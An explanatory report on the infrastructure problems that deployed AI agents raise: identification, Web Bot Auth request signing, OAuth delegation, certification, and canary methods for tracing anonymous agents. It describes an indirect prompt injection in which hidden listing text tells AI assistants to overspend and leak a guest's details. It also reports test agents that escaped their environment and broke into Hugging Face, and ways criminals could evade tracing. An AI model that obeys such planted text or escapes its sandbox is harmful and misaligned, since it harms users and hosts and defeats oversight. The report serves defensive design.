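# The infrastructure problems that mass deployment of AI agents will create

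## What changes when software agents use systems built for people?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions, such as browsing the web, writing code or buying things, with limited step-by-step direction from a person. Agents now use airline websites, email accounts, online shops and payment pages that were designed for people. As more agents arrive, the people who run these services need to know which agent is calling and what it may do, share out capacity, stop floods of messages, move money, and decide who pays for mistakes.

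*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots and ordinary software. A chatbot deals only with its user, but an agent also acts on the outside world, for instance on a flight-booking site. An agent can also take a vague request and work out the missing steps, instead of following a fixed procedure as ordinary software does.

Suppose a traveller named Ruth asks an agent to book four days in Lisbon in March for under $1,200. Ruth is the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. The company that runs the agent for her is the operator, which may have built the underlying model or rent one from a separate developer. The airline, the guesthouse and the booking site are counterparties, as is anyone else the agent deals with, including other agents. The booking is handled by an agent instance, which is one running copy of the agent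 with its own user, memory, tools and history. Chan and colleagues compare instances to the processes on a computer, where one program can run many times and each run has its own number. Websites need to distinguish between instances because two instances of the same product can deserve quite different treatment if one is working for Ruth and the other for a fraudster.

### How widely people use agents

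How common agents are depends heavily on what one counts, but they are still rare on ordinary websites. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) counted 9.8 million visitors over 30 days ending in late November and classed 0.2% of them as agents browsing for a person, or about 1 in 300 after removing ordinary bots. The count covers only agents that drive a full web browser, and the data come from a few dozen customers of a detection service that Packer runs. Because Packer sells agent detection, he has little reason to make agents look scarce, which makes the low figure somewhat more credible.

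Agent use looks larger when measured by number of users. At its developer conference in late September 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT Work and Codex, its agent for coding and office tasks, had more than 35 million weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is about 3% of the 1.2 billion weekly users in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Much of this work takes place in files and code, so it would not appear in a shop's visitor log.

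*40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 7,675 American adults, in which 8% said they used agentic AI and 40% said they would hand over at least one everyday task. The public relations firm behind the survey sells advice on how brands appear in AI answers, and it did not disclose in its release how it had defined agents to respondents. Booking a restaurant was the most popular task on the survey's list, at 12%. Google's AI search mode has made such bookings for American users since November 2025, so Ruth's trip is a modest step beyond what people already delegate.

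### Booking a trip, from login to payment

Ruth's agent starts by logging in to her account on a travel site. Authentication means checking that a caller is who it claims to be, and this site does that with a password. Ruth has given the agent hers, so it passes. The site is working as designed, but it records a login by Ruth while she is asleep, because it wrongly assumes that each account is used by one person. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes sharing passwords with agents as already common and warns that consumer businesses may struggle to distinguish the agent from the human.

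Several agents may also be using the same login. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex usage data by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, who are largely OpenAI staff, found that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. If Ruth has one instance looking at flights and another at hotels, on the site they look like a single customer doing two things at once.

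Authorization, which means deciding what a caller is allowed to do, is a separate matter. A site that mistakes the agent for Ruth lets it do everything she can, including cancel her other bookings, change her address and spend her loyalty points, when she wanted it only to search and make one purchase. Delegation means giving another party only part of one's authority, and the web has ways to do it. When a person lets a calendar app read an email account without giving the app the password, the email provider issues a token, a string of characters that represents that limited permission. Ruth can use such a method only if the travel site offers one and her agent's operator supports it.

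Much of the official work on this problem starts with agents unlike Ruth's. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a NIST project on identification, authorization and delegation for agents. The first phase covers only agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation can see both the agents and the systems they reach. Later work may cover external agents from untrusted sources, which is how the travel site would see Ruth's agent.

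The agent then searches for flights. A four-day trip in March can begin on any of 28 days, so if Ruth could leave from three airports and the agent compares five booking sites, a full comparison takes 420 searches. A person would give up after perhaps twenty. Travel site owners size their servers and set their rate limits (caps on how many requests one caller may make in a given time) on the assumption that requests come at human speed. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the security company HUMAN found that 85% of the agent requests it recorded in October 2026 went to product and search pages.

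Reading pages during a search exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which someone places text where an agent will read it and the agent wrongly obeys it as an instruction. A dishonest guesthouse owner might add a line to a listing, in white letters on a white background, telling AI assistants to choose the most expensive room and send over the guest's contact details. Ruth would not see the line. The language model inside the agent receives her request and the page as the same kind of text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish her instructions from anyone else's. Security specialists call this indirect injection because the instruction is in material the agent has fetched. In a direct injection, the attacker puts the instruction in the agent's own input. Chan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who uses an injection to drain a user's bank account. The more authority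 Ruth has given the agent, the more an attacker can do with a successful injection.

The agent then writes to guesthouses to ask about late arrival and a discount. Ruth might have written to three, since each message would have taken her several minutes. Her agent can write to forty for almost nothing, and each message will be fluent and specific to the place. Recipients have long treated a detailed enquiry as a rough sign of serious interest because it took time to write. That inference fails once writing a message takes nobody any time. Complaint desks and reporting systems have the same weakness, and so do agents themselves. Chan and colleagues expect that any system for broadcasting messages between agents could become a source of spam.

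Merchants and banks treat a press of the checkout button as a decision made at that moment by a person looking at the price. But agents also reach checkouts. They did so in 25% of the agent sessions in a Microsoft study, cited by Packer, of sites that use the company's analytics tool Clarity. Microsoft Clarity's *The Next 5 Years of Clarity* raises the question, for anyone reading the sales data, of whether the user was the human who gave the instruction or the agent that performed the steps.

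Having the agent stop and ask for permission helps up to a point. NIST warns of consent fatigue, and compares it to an attack in which criminals send login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim approves one to make them stop. A person whose agent asks for permission twenty times a day learns to press "allow" without reading, so a recorded approval is no longer evidence that the person made a decision.

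Suppose, finally, that the agent booked a nonrefundable ticket for May instead of March. Commerce depends on being able to hold an identifiable party responsible, and here that could be Ruth, the operator, the developer of the model, the travel site if its date picker was misleading, or whoever planted a hidden instruction. The agent is not a legal entity, so Ruth cannot sue it. If it used her password, the site's log identifies only her. NIST describes this as a loss of non-repudiation, the ability to prove afterwards that a particular party took a particular action, and singles out financial transactions and health information as areas that depend on it. An agent without an account leaves even less evidence of who was responsible.

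### Why better agents would not be enough

Only the hidden instruction and the wrong month in this story require a defective agent. The other problems come from the way many agents, principals and services interact, and they can appear even if every agent works as intended.

Ruth's 420 searches are a sensible way to find a cheap flight, but ten thousand travellers doing the same produce 4.2 million searches. If 500 people planning a trip to the same town each have an agent write to forty of its hundred guesthouses, the average owner receives 200 polite, honest enquiries, nearly all of which will come to nothing. At the login page, a loyal agent using Ruth's password looks much the same as a thief using it, so the site's owner has to admit both or turn both away. Even when an agent buys exactly what Ruth asked for, the merchant has no good evidence of her request if she later denies making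 it. Losses can also occur without an error. If Ruth asks for "somewhere quiet and central", the agent may make a reasonable choice that she hates, and somebody has to absorb the cost of the room.

This problem may be worse when a few companies' agents make most of the requests. In the October figures from HUMAN that Rijo reported, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 89% of agent requests, and Meta's agent Muse for 59%. When most agents share a few designs, a default that is harmless in one agent, such as rechecking a fare every ten minutes, repeats across all of them at once.

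Operators could ease some of these problems by building agents that search less, write fewer letters and identify themselves. Because there are so few large operators, this would be easier to arrange than in a fragmented market. But an operator that does this alone gives its customers worse service, since its agent finds fewer fares and gets fewer replies. The businesses and people an agent deals with also cannot tell from outside whether it behaves this way. Shopping agents make up only 0.2% of visitors, so few sites can be under strain from them, and the argument about crowding is mostly a forecast for now. The password problem, however, arises as soon as one agent logs in as its user.

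### Agent infrastructure

Chan and colleagues propose a general response to this kind of problem, which they call agent infrastructure. It consists of shared systems and protocols outside agents that shape what agents can do to the world. They distinguish it from system-level interventions, which change the agent itself through training, prompting or filtering of the training data, and which are the focus of most research on safe and useful agents. Agent infrastructure also excludes the memory systems and cloud computers that an agent needs to run.

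The paper compares infrastructure for agents to road safety measures. Driver training changes the driver, while traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras change the conditions under which all drivers meet. These measures help even excellent drivers, who still need some way to settle who goes first at a junction. The two approaches support each other. Web browsers warn people away from sites that lack an encrypted connection, and the paper suggests that a certification scheme could similarly warn counterparties away from agents that lack certain safeguards, which would give developers a reason to add them. The comparison makes the proposal look stronger than it is in one respect, because a public authority installs traffic lights and can fine those who ignore them, while much of the infrastructure for agents depends on companies choosing to adopt it.

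Chan and colleagues sort agent infrastructure by three functions. Attribution infrastructure ties actions and properties to particular agents, their users or other parties. Interaction infrastructure shapes how agents deal with counterparties. Agent channels, for example, give agent traffic a separate route into a service. Response infrastructure helps detect and repair harm, including through rollbacks that undo an agent's actions. The five demands fit these functions roughly as follows.

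| Demand | Assumption that fails | Main function |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing which agent is calling and what it may do | One account is one person | Attribution |
| Sharing capacity | Requests come at human speed | Interaction |
| Stopping floods of messages | Writing a message costs someone time | Interaction |
| Moving money | A human decides at the moment of payment | Interaction |
| Deciding who pays for mistakes | Someone identifiable can be held to account | Response |

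The last two rows, payment and mistakes, fit the paper's categories least well. The paper has no separate heading for payment. Its closest category is commitment devices, such as escrow, which hold parties to an agreement. A mandate, a signed record of what a user has allowed an agent to buy, is as much a tool for attribution as for interaction. The paper's response tools can report a mistake or reverse a transaction, but contracts and courts still have to determine who should bear a loss that can't be reversed.

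Chan and colleagues note that some measures become useful sooner than others, though they take no position on which to build first. Rollbacks and oversight layers, which let a person intervene in an agent's actions, are useful to the first company that installs them. An identifier for agents is of little use until many counterparties recognise it, yet several of the other measures depend on being able to attribute actions to an agent or its operator. A site cannot cap one agent's requests without knowing which requests come from that agent, and a person cannot claim against an operator they cannot identify.

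## How can a service tell which agent is calling and who is behind it?

Every request to a website carries some information about its sender. The User-Agent string is a short label with the name and version of the browser or other program, and the IP address identifies the internet connection the request came from. Many agent operators identify their traffic by putting a distinctive name in the User-Agent string and publishing a list of their IP addresses.

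The label is easy to forge, because anyone can write any name in it. Websites also use it to decide which version of a page to send. Ruth's agent drives a copy of Chromium, the open-source browser underlying Google Chrome. If the operator replaces "Chromium" in the label with the agent's own name, pages may break, but if the operator leaves the label unchanged, the agent looks like any other visitor.

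IP addresses are harder to forge but often point to the wrong company. Many operators rent computers from a cloud provider, which publishes the addresses as its own. The operator then publishes them again as its agent's, but little connects that list to the business renting the machines. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive, takes specialist knowledge, and may bring a bad reputation from the previous owner.

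Operators could instead give each site a secret key and send it with every request. Two companies with a contract can manage this, but an agent that might visit any site on the web would need an arrangement with every site. As more sites hold a secret, it can leak from more places and becomes harder to replace.

Meunier and Major (2026) set out these objections in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* and propose a replacement called Web Bot Auth. Thibault Meunier works at Cloudflare, which delivers and filters traffic for many websites, and Sandor Major works at Google. Their document is a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules.

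### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth uses pairs of cryptographic keys. The operator keeps a private key for making signatures and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to make them. The site's owner and the operator need no prior contact.

Suppose the company that runs Ruth's agent owns the domain agent.example, and the agent is looking for flights on travel.example. Its request might look like this, with the long values cut short and one header split over several lines:

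```
GET /flights?to=LIS&depart=2027-03-04 HTTP/1.1
Host: travel.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
                 "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796428800;
                 expires=1796429100;
                 keyid="NFcW...";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:gHzp...:
```

Any browser would send the first two lines, which give the page and the site. Web Bot Auth adds three headers, tied together by the label `sig1`:

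- `Signature-Agent` gives the domain where the operator publishes its public keys.
- `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers. Here that is the method (GET, a request to read something), the authority (travel.example), the path (/flights) and the `Signature-Agent` header itself. The `created` and `expires` values count seconds since the start of 1970, and they give this signature a life of five minutes. The `keyid` is a fingerprint of the public key, and the `tag` marks the signature as belonging to Web Bot Auth.
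- `Signature` is the result of applying the private key to everything that `Signature-Input` lists.

When the request arrives, the travel site's software fetches a file of public keys from a standard location on agent.example. It picks the key with the matching fingerprint and checks the signature against the request it received. If anyone has altered a covered item in transit, the check fails. The software keeps a copy of the key file so it doesn't have to fetch the file again for later requests from the same agent. A company such as Cloudflare can do this for the site.

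Sometimes the key file is unavailable, for instance because the operator's server is down. Meunier and Major want sites to record such a request as "unverified" rather than "invalid", since an outage at one operator would otherwise make all its genuine requests look forged.

The expiry time limits replay attacks, in which someone copies a signed request and sends it again. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. It requires a signature to cover little more than the site's domain, so anyone who copies a minimal one can reuse it for any page and any action on that site until it expires. The signature in the example is much more limited. A thief could use it for only five minutes and only to read the flights page, but could still change the destination, because the signed path does not include the part of the address after the question mark. Operators can also sign the full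 web address, but an intermediary might rearrange it and invalidate a legitimate signature.

A more serious gap for an agent that buys things is the body of the request, which holds the contents of a submitted form. No standard component of the signature covers the body, so an operator that wants to protect it must add a digest, a short code computed from the body. Meunier and Major left this optional because most automated traffic only reads pages. A site can also require a one-time number in each signature and refuse repeats, but it must then keep a reliable record of the numbers already used.

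If someone steals the private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from its file. Sites keep accepting the stolen key until their saved copies of the file expire, which takes up to a day under the draft's example settings. The draft gives the operator no way to warn sites sooner.

The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group adopted the document on 1 September 2026, replacing an earlier draft by the same two engineers. Meunier and Major intend it to become a full standard, but it is still version 00 and expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Some operators already use the system, including a few that still send an older form of the `Signature-Agent` header. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that the bot-detection company DataDome found Meta had begun signing some requests from Muse around 12 October, without an announcement,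 and that few requests carried a signature by the end of the month. Muse made most of the agent requests in HUMAN's October count, so a site that accepted only signed requests from agents that month would have turned away a large share of real agent requests.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever signed the covered parts of the message holds a private key matching a public key published at a particular web address. The address stays the same when the operator changes its keys, so the owner of the site receiving the message can recognise a returning caller, keep a history of its behaviour, cap its requests or block it.

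Meunier and Major acknowledge that the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone has authorized the request. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. If the travel site blocks that domain, the fraudster can register another. Its designers did not try to prevent this; they built the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. Reyzelman (2026) writes in *Intent, Not Identity* that the web's new identity layer lets a site learn who is visiting but not whether to let them in. Web Bot Auth does less than that, since it shows only that the visitor is the same one as before.

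A disposable identifier is still useful, because an operator with a long, clean record loses that record by moving to a new address. Site owners can give known addresses more freedom than new ones. This caution disadvantages small, honest newcomers, who look the same as fraudsters on their first day.

Most web requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature is not evidence of anything about the sender. This limits the usefulness of a rule such as "no signature, no entry", which appears in a checklist in Loosemore's *Know Your Agent* (2026), a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses. The rule works on agents that identify themselves, but Loosemore points out that others act inside the customer's own browser or app and may be indistinguishable from the customer. An operator can therefore avoid the rule by not identifying its agent.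 Loosemore proposes adding limits on the action itself, such as a spending cap or a fresh request for confirmation, that apply whether a person or an agent is acting.

### Software, instance, operator and principal

An agent's "identity" can mean any of four facts, and a system that supplies one often leaves out the others.

| Whose identity | In Ruth's booking | What the travel site could do with it |
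|---|---|---|
| The software | The booking agent as a product, in a certain version | Block a version with a known fault |
| The instance | The running copy that is comparing hotels for Ruth | Stop one copy that is stuck in a loop |
| The operator | The company that runs the agent | Complain, sign a contract or sue |
| The principal | Ruth | Recognise a customer and hold her to a purchase |

Engineers have often failed to distinguish the software from the instance, which is one running copy of it. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a discussion of this at the IETF 127 standards meeting about OAuth, a common system for issuing limited-permission tokens like the calendar app's. OAuth gives each client program an identifier, but its designers were not always precise about whether it identifies the software or an instance. The difference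 matters more once an agent can create a subagent to do part of a job, because the site then has to decide whether it is dealing with the same caller.

For most bots, the operator and the principal used to be the same party. Google, for example, both runs and directs its search crawler. *The age of agents*, a Cloudflare blog post by Lee, explains that individual users now direct bots too. Cloudflare's public directory of bots therefore marks each entry as "direct" if the operator controls it, or "intermediary" if end users can. Cloudflare's Browser Run service, which lets agents and other programs use browsers on Cloudflare's computers, is an intermediary. A signature from Browser Run identifies Cloudflare, which may know nothing about the trip that somebody's agent is booking through the service.

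An agent and an intermediary can each sign the same request. In an example from the draft standard, Alice's agent signs a request and a remote browser signs it again on the way to the site. The two signatures are evidence that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent gave the browser permission to act for it, because delegation needs a separate mechanism.

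If a site's owner can identify only an agent's operator, and one customer of a popular agent is testing stolen card numbers, the owner can block everyone who uses that agent or nobody. Cloudflare's position paper *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), published on 5 November, treats a site's inability to see the user behind the agent as the central problem with agents that run on an operator's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare now offers its customers a Hashed User ID, which lets them act against one account behind a shared agent. A hash is a scrambled code computed from another value, and the same value always gives the same code, so a site can recognise a returning account without learning whose it is.

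### Agent IDs, certificates and identity binding

Chan and colleagues propose three further tools for attribution. One is an agent ID, a unique identifier for a single instance that can carry useful information such as a description of the system or the results of an audit. If an agent splits a harmful task among several subagents, an ID could connect them to the agent that created them. It could also show that the same instance caused trouble on five sites. OAuth tokens can't link an agent's activity across services because each service issues its own.

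The closest thing under discussion at the IETF is the Signature Agent Card. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion proposal to Web Bot Auth, describes it as a file in which an operator states an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. However, the card covers the service as a whole, so it would not distinguish Ruth's instance from a stranger's. And because the operator writes the card, a dishonest operator can fill it with false claims.

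Certification is meant to deal with false claims. A certificate is a statement about an agent that its counterparties can check, for example about which tools it can use, how much it may do without human approval, or whether it deletes sensitive information afterwards. An outside auditor, the user or the operator could make the statement. Certification infrastructure has to let people issue, verify and revoke certificates. It also has to show that a certificate belongs to the agent now calling.

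Cloudflare already runs something close to this. It labels a bot or agent "Verified" if it identifies itself reliably and behaves well. The bot can identify itself through a Web Bot Auth signature or an older method, such as a published list of IP addresses with a stable label. Behaving well means keeping to reasonable request rates and obeying robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists what bots may visit. Cloudflare's staff can check both from the traffic that crosses the company's network, but they could not check this way whether Ruth's agent forgets her passport number after the booking. Chan and colleagues warn that certificates for properties nobody can verify would create false confidence, and that claims about an agent's future behaviour may go out of date as it keeps running.

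Certifiers can also be careless or have the wrong incentives. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later called TrustArc, which sold privacy seals to websites. The company claimed to verify sites' privacy policies but often made no checks. The paper also cites a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. The cause is adverse selection, because a seal helps a dubious site more than a well-known shop that customers already trust, and so dubious sites are the most eager to apply when the seal is easy to get. Agent certificates could have the same problem if operators pay for them and nobody audits the certifier. Cloudflare's behaviour test offers some protection, because the company can check an applicant's traffic against its promises.

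Identity binding connects an agent, or something it has done, to a legal person, such as an individual or a company. It involves checking the person's identity and then linking that identity to the agent. Chan and colleagues compare it to car registration, in which a number plate leads to a driver through a registry. The plate doesn't show the driver's name, and an agent's link to a person need not be public either. A registry of agents might open its records only for legal action, or confirm only that some real person is responsible. Several parties can be bound to one agent, including an employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its work and an insurer that has agreed to cover its mistakes.

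Binding an agent to a legal identity addresses a weakness in Web Bot Auth: a fraudster can buy a new domain for a few dollars. Legal identities are in more limited supply, so binding helps defend against Sybil attacks, in which someone creates many identities to get round a per-identity rule. Chan and colleagues mention a fraud against Spotify in which one person generated songs, created many fake accounts to play them, and collected millions of dollars. Binding each account to a checked identity would have made that harder, though a determined fraudster can still use stolen documents or set up shell companies.

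### Tracing an agent that nobody has identified

Signatures, certificates and registries all depend on the operator taking part. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct it. OpenAI's staff had separately noticed strange activity in their test. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) notes that the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected. Nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

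The difficulty, as they describe it, is that the evidence is split between the victim and the vendor, the company that hosts the agent's language model. The victim can see what the agent does, and the vendor has logs that connect every call to the model with a customer's account. But the vendor does not know which of its many sessions caused the harm, and the victim does not know which vendor to ask.

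Chocron and colleagues propose linking an agent's activity to the vendor account behind it with a canary, a distinctive piece of content placed where the agent will read it. Suppose an agent is sending scam messages. An authorised investigator, perhaps from the police or a platform's abuse team, takes over the victim's side of the conversation and mentions an invented reference code. The agent passes the message to its language model, so the code ends up in the vendor's log. The investigator notes the time and asks each participating vendor to search for the code in a narrow window around that time. The vendor that finds it can warn or suspend the account, or hand over its details through a legal process. If the investigator cannot contact the agent directly, they have to place the canary somewhere the agent is likely to visit next, such as a file on a server it is about to search, and they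 will get no match if they guess wrong.

A criminal can defeat an exact code by having another program paraphrase everything before it reaches the vendor. For such cases, the researchers use properties of the content that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or a web page's layout. Each property is common on its own, so the investigator draws a secret combination from a longer list. If the investigator plants five, the vendor might report every session in which its classifier detects at least three. A criminal who knows the whole list still doesn't know which properties the investigator drew.

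The team tested the method in three settings. For conversations, they generated 200,000 artificial ones of twelve turns each. For web pages, they planted canaries in 10,000 real pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked pages. For hacking, they built an agent on a small open model and gave it fifteen custom puzzles, each requiring it to break into a web application and find a hidden string.

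Exact codes worked almost perfectly against operators who were not trying to hide. The researchers recovered every code they had placed in a conversation or in a server's responses to the hacking agent. Ordinary processing of web pages destroyed some codes, especially when a language model extracted the content first, but codes in visible text survived more often than those in hidden parts of the page.

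The results for secret combinations varied much more. The table gives the share of marked sessions that the vendor's search found when five properties were planted, and the share of unmarked sessions that it wrongly matched.

| Setting | Matches needed | No evasion | Everything paraphrased | Listed properties rewritten | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
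| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In the "rewritten" column, the criminal knows the full list and rewrites every listed property that appears. Detection falls most for conversations because each property appears in only one short message, whereas a web page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text. Planting nine properties raised detection to 84.7% of rewritten conversations, at a setting lenient enough to catch every unaltered conversation.

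Even at a low false-match rate, most of the flagged sessions can be innocent. If 10,000 sessions are active during the search window, a rate of 10.6% flags about 1,060 innocent sessions and the guilty one. A stricter rule for web pages, requiring six matches out of seven, cut the rate to 0.23%, or about 23 innocent sessions, but found only 76.7% of the marked ones. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the output as a ranked list for people to review. Investigators could shorten the list by planting a new combination in a second exchange and keeping only the accounts that match both times.

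The researchers' main argument that the method can work against criminals is that evading it makes an agent less useful. In a test with six planted properties, rewriting cut the hacking agent's success rate from 39% to 17%. In the test with nine properties, it removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers from conversations. A criminal could instead discard any input that contains too many listed properties, but would then lose 84% of ordinary conversations or 46% of ordinary web pages. This argument is weaker for scams than for hacking, because a scammer whose messages cost almost nothing may accept losing most conversations if the rest are untraceable.

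The detection rates may also be somewhat inflated. The marked examples for web pages and hacking were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to work with, and the researchers did not compare examples of equal length. The false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 sessions. The researchers also used only their own data, so the study cannot show how readily a real vendor would cooperate.

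The method fails if the operator runs the model on its own computers, because no vendor has a log. It also needs vendors that keep logs, search them honestly and don't warn the customer. Even a correct match identifies only an account, which the criminal may have opened with a stolen identity. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, so a canary could have led to the source if the company had agreed to search the logs of its own internal tests.

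### What identification reveals about the user

Better attribution also makes it easier to track the people agents serve. Flanagan, who writes about digital identity, worries that an agent's dealings can expose more than ordinary browsing does. Data brokers can already learn that someone has looked at several airline websites. An agent's instructions might show that the person needs a flight that suits a medical condition, has a fixed budget, and is travelling to a job interview their employer does not know about. No single company needs all of that information, but if each receives its part of the request with the same identifier, anyone who obtains their records can combine them.

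Flanagan accepts that there are good reasons to identify agents, above all to settle who is liable when something goes wrong, but she objects to collecting more information than a given purpose requires. A site can establish that an agent has authority to make a booking without learning who granted it, and it can know that a caller is software without knowing whose. Web Bot Auth similarly advises operators to avoid permanent identifiers where they can and to use keys that stand for a company or a role, because a key tied to one person would let sites track that person.

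Chan and colleagues want agent IDs partly so that investigators can see that one agent harmed people on several sites, but Flanagan fears that kind of linking. IDs could also help attackers. Someone who obtained the logs could identify a wealthy user's agent, find out which sites it visits most and plant prompt injections there.

One response is to have an intermediary hold the identity. Ruth's operator, or a separate registry, would know who she is, while the airline and the guesthouse would each receive only a code. Chan and colleagues compare this to internet service providers, which can share information about a customer in response to a criminal investigation. If the intermediary computes the code from Ruth's account number alone, the airline and the guesthouse receive the same code and can use it to combine their records on her. If it also uses each site's name, they receive different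 codes. Each site can still block a troublesome customer, but investigators have to go through the intermediary to link incidents across sites. The canary method limits disclosure in a similar way, because the vendor searches its own logs and the investigator sees nothing from unrelated sessions.

This protects Ruth from the sites but not from the intermediary. Her operator already has her full request, including the budget and the reasons behind it, and a registry covering millions of people would attract thieves. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even the threat of losing anonymity can endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers, and conclude that identity binding will not suit every use of agents. They leave open who should be able to ask an intermediary for a name and on what grounds it should agree.

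## How can an agent prove what it has been allowed to do?

A travel site owner who knows which company runs Ruth's agent still has to find out what she has allowed the agent to do. The site's records don't help with this if the agent has logged in with her password.

If Ruth's account cancels a hotel booking, the log entry is the same whether she did it, the agent misread her request, or a hidden instruction misled the agent. A community group of the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, warned NIST in March that this ambiguity carries over to every security monitoring system and compliance report that uses the log. Members of the group had seen private equity firms let AI assistants use people's logins to reach email and shared documents. Their reports show that even firms with a lot to lose from a leak do this, but not how common the practice is.

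Instead, developers often give an agent an API key, a long string that a program sends to show which account it is using. NIST objects that such a key usually gives access to everything the service offers, works for anyone who obtains it, and often sits unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent installed on Ruth's laptop may need neither a password nor a key. If it runs under her user account, it can open any file or program that she can.

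*AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, describes a partial remedy in which a vault holds the credentials and gives the agent only a reference to them. An attacker who tricks the agent can't make it reveal a password it has never seen, but may still get it to use the account.

### How an OAuth token limits access

If the travel site supports OAuth, the system behind the calendar app's limited permission, the usual process goes like this:

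1. The agent's operator sends Ruth to the travel site's own login page, along with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes.
2. Ruth logs in there, so the agent never receives her password. The site shows her the scopes and she agrees to them.
3. The site sends her browser back to the operator with a one-time code.
4. The operator's server exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The agent attaches the token to each request. The site checks that the token is genuine and still in date, and that its scopes cover the request.

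The contents of the token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.travel.example",
  "sub": "ruth-8841",
  "client_id": "agent.example",
  "scope": "flights:search bookings:create",
  "exp": 1796432400
}
```

The first three lines give the issuer, the user and the operator's software. The last gives the expiry time, typically about an hour after the site issued the token. The site can record that agent.example made a booking for Ruth. A request to cancel her other bookings fails because no scope covers it. Ruth can withdraw the permission without changing her password. When the token expires, the operator can usually use a longer-lived refresh token to get a new one, so the agent can keep working without Ruth present.

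Scopes tend to be coarse. The `bookings:create` scope, for example, would let the agent reserve a $6,000 suite. NIST points to the Rich Authorization Requests extension, which can carry details such as a destination, a maximum price and a number of bookings. The site and the operator still have to agree on what each detail means.

A basic access token also works for anyone who copies it. Another extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties the token to a private key that the agent must use to sign each request, much as it would under Web Bot Auth. A thief then needs the key as well as the token. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

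According to *AI Identity*, agents can violate two assumptions in OAuth's design. OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent when a program first asks for access, and that permission passes only once, from the user to a single program. But Ruth's agent may discover at 3 a.m. that it needs access to a second site, or may hand part of the job to a subagent. *AI Identity* argues that developers who use OAuth unmodified end up either letting the agent reuse the user's token as though it were the user, or issuing broad, permanent keys. A related standard called CIBA helps with the first assumption by letting Ruth approve a request from another device, for instance by tapping a notification on her phone, but it doesn't address subagents.

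### Credentials that name the user, the agent and the limits

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that let a service verify that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that the person has permitted the action. The credentials build on OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that services use to identify users. An OpenID provider is a company that confirms users' identities to other services, as Google does for many websites.

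Ruth first logs in to her provider and registers the agent, a step the operator could do for her automatically. The agent then carries three tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies Ruth, exactly as in an ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent. It can also describe what the agent can and can't do, and how it relates to other AI systems.
- The delegation token is the new part. Ruth signs it, and it sets out the agent's limits, when they expire and where a service can check whether she has revoked them. It also contains references to the other two tokens, such as hashes of them, so nobody can attach her permission to a different agent.

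The description of the agent is useful even when everyone is honest. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent can read only text. The agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials, receives a record that includes a specialist's video assessment, and suggests a diagnosis without using the video. The doctor overlooks a standard caveat about missing information. If the agent's token had included this limitation, the portal could have asked for a person to review the video.

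Specifying what an agent may do is harder than identifying it. South and colleagues distinguish resource scoping, which lists the files, sites or accounts an agent may use, from task scoping, which describes what it may do with them. Ordinary software can reliably enforce a rule that a folder is read-only, but not an instruction like "plan me a nice trip". The researchers therefore base permissions on resource rules and use a language model to help write them. A user might ask for access to everything about one project except the financial folders. The model turns that request into a precise list, which the user corrects and approves.

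However, the user may miss a mistake in a long list, and the list can go out of date as people add folders. An attacker who slips an instruction into the drafting step could also widen the permissions before the user sees them. South and colleagues acknowledge these problems but leave testing of the translation, the step that makes their system convenient, to future work.

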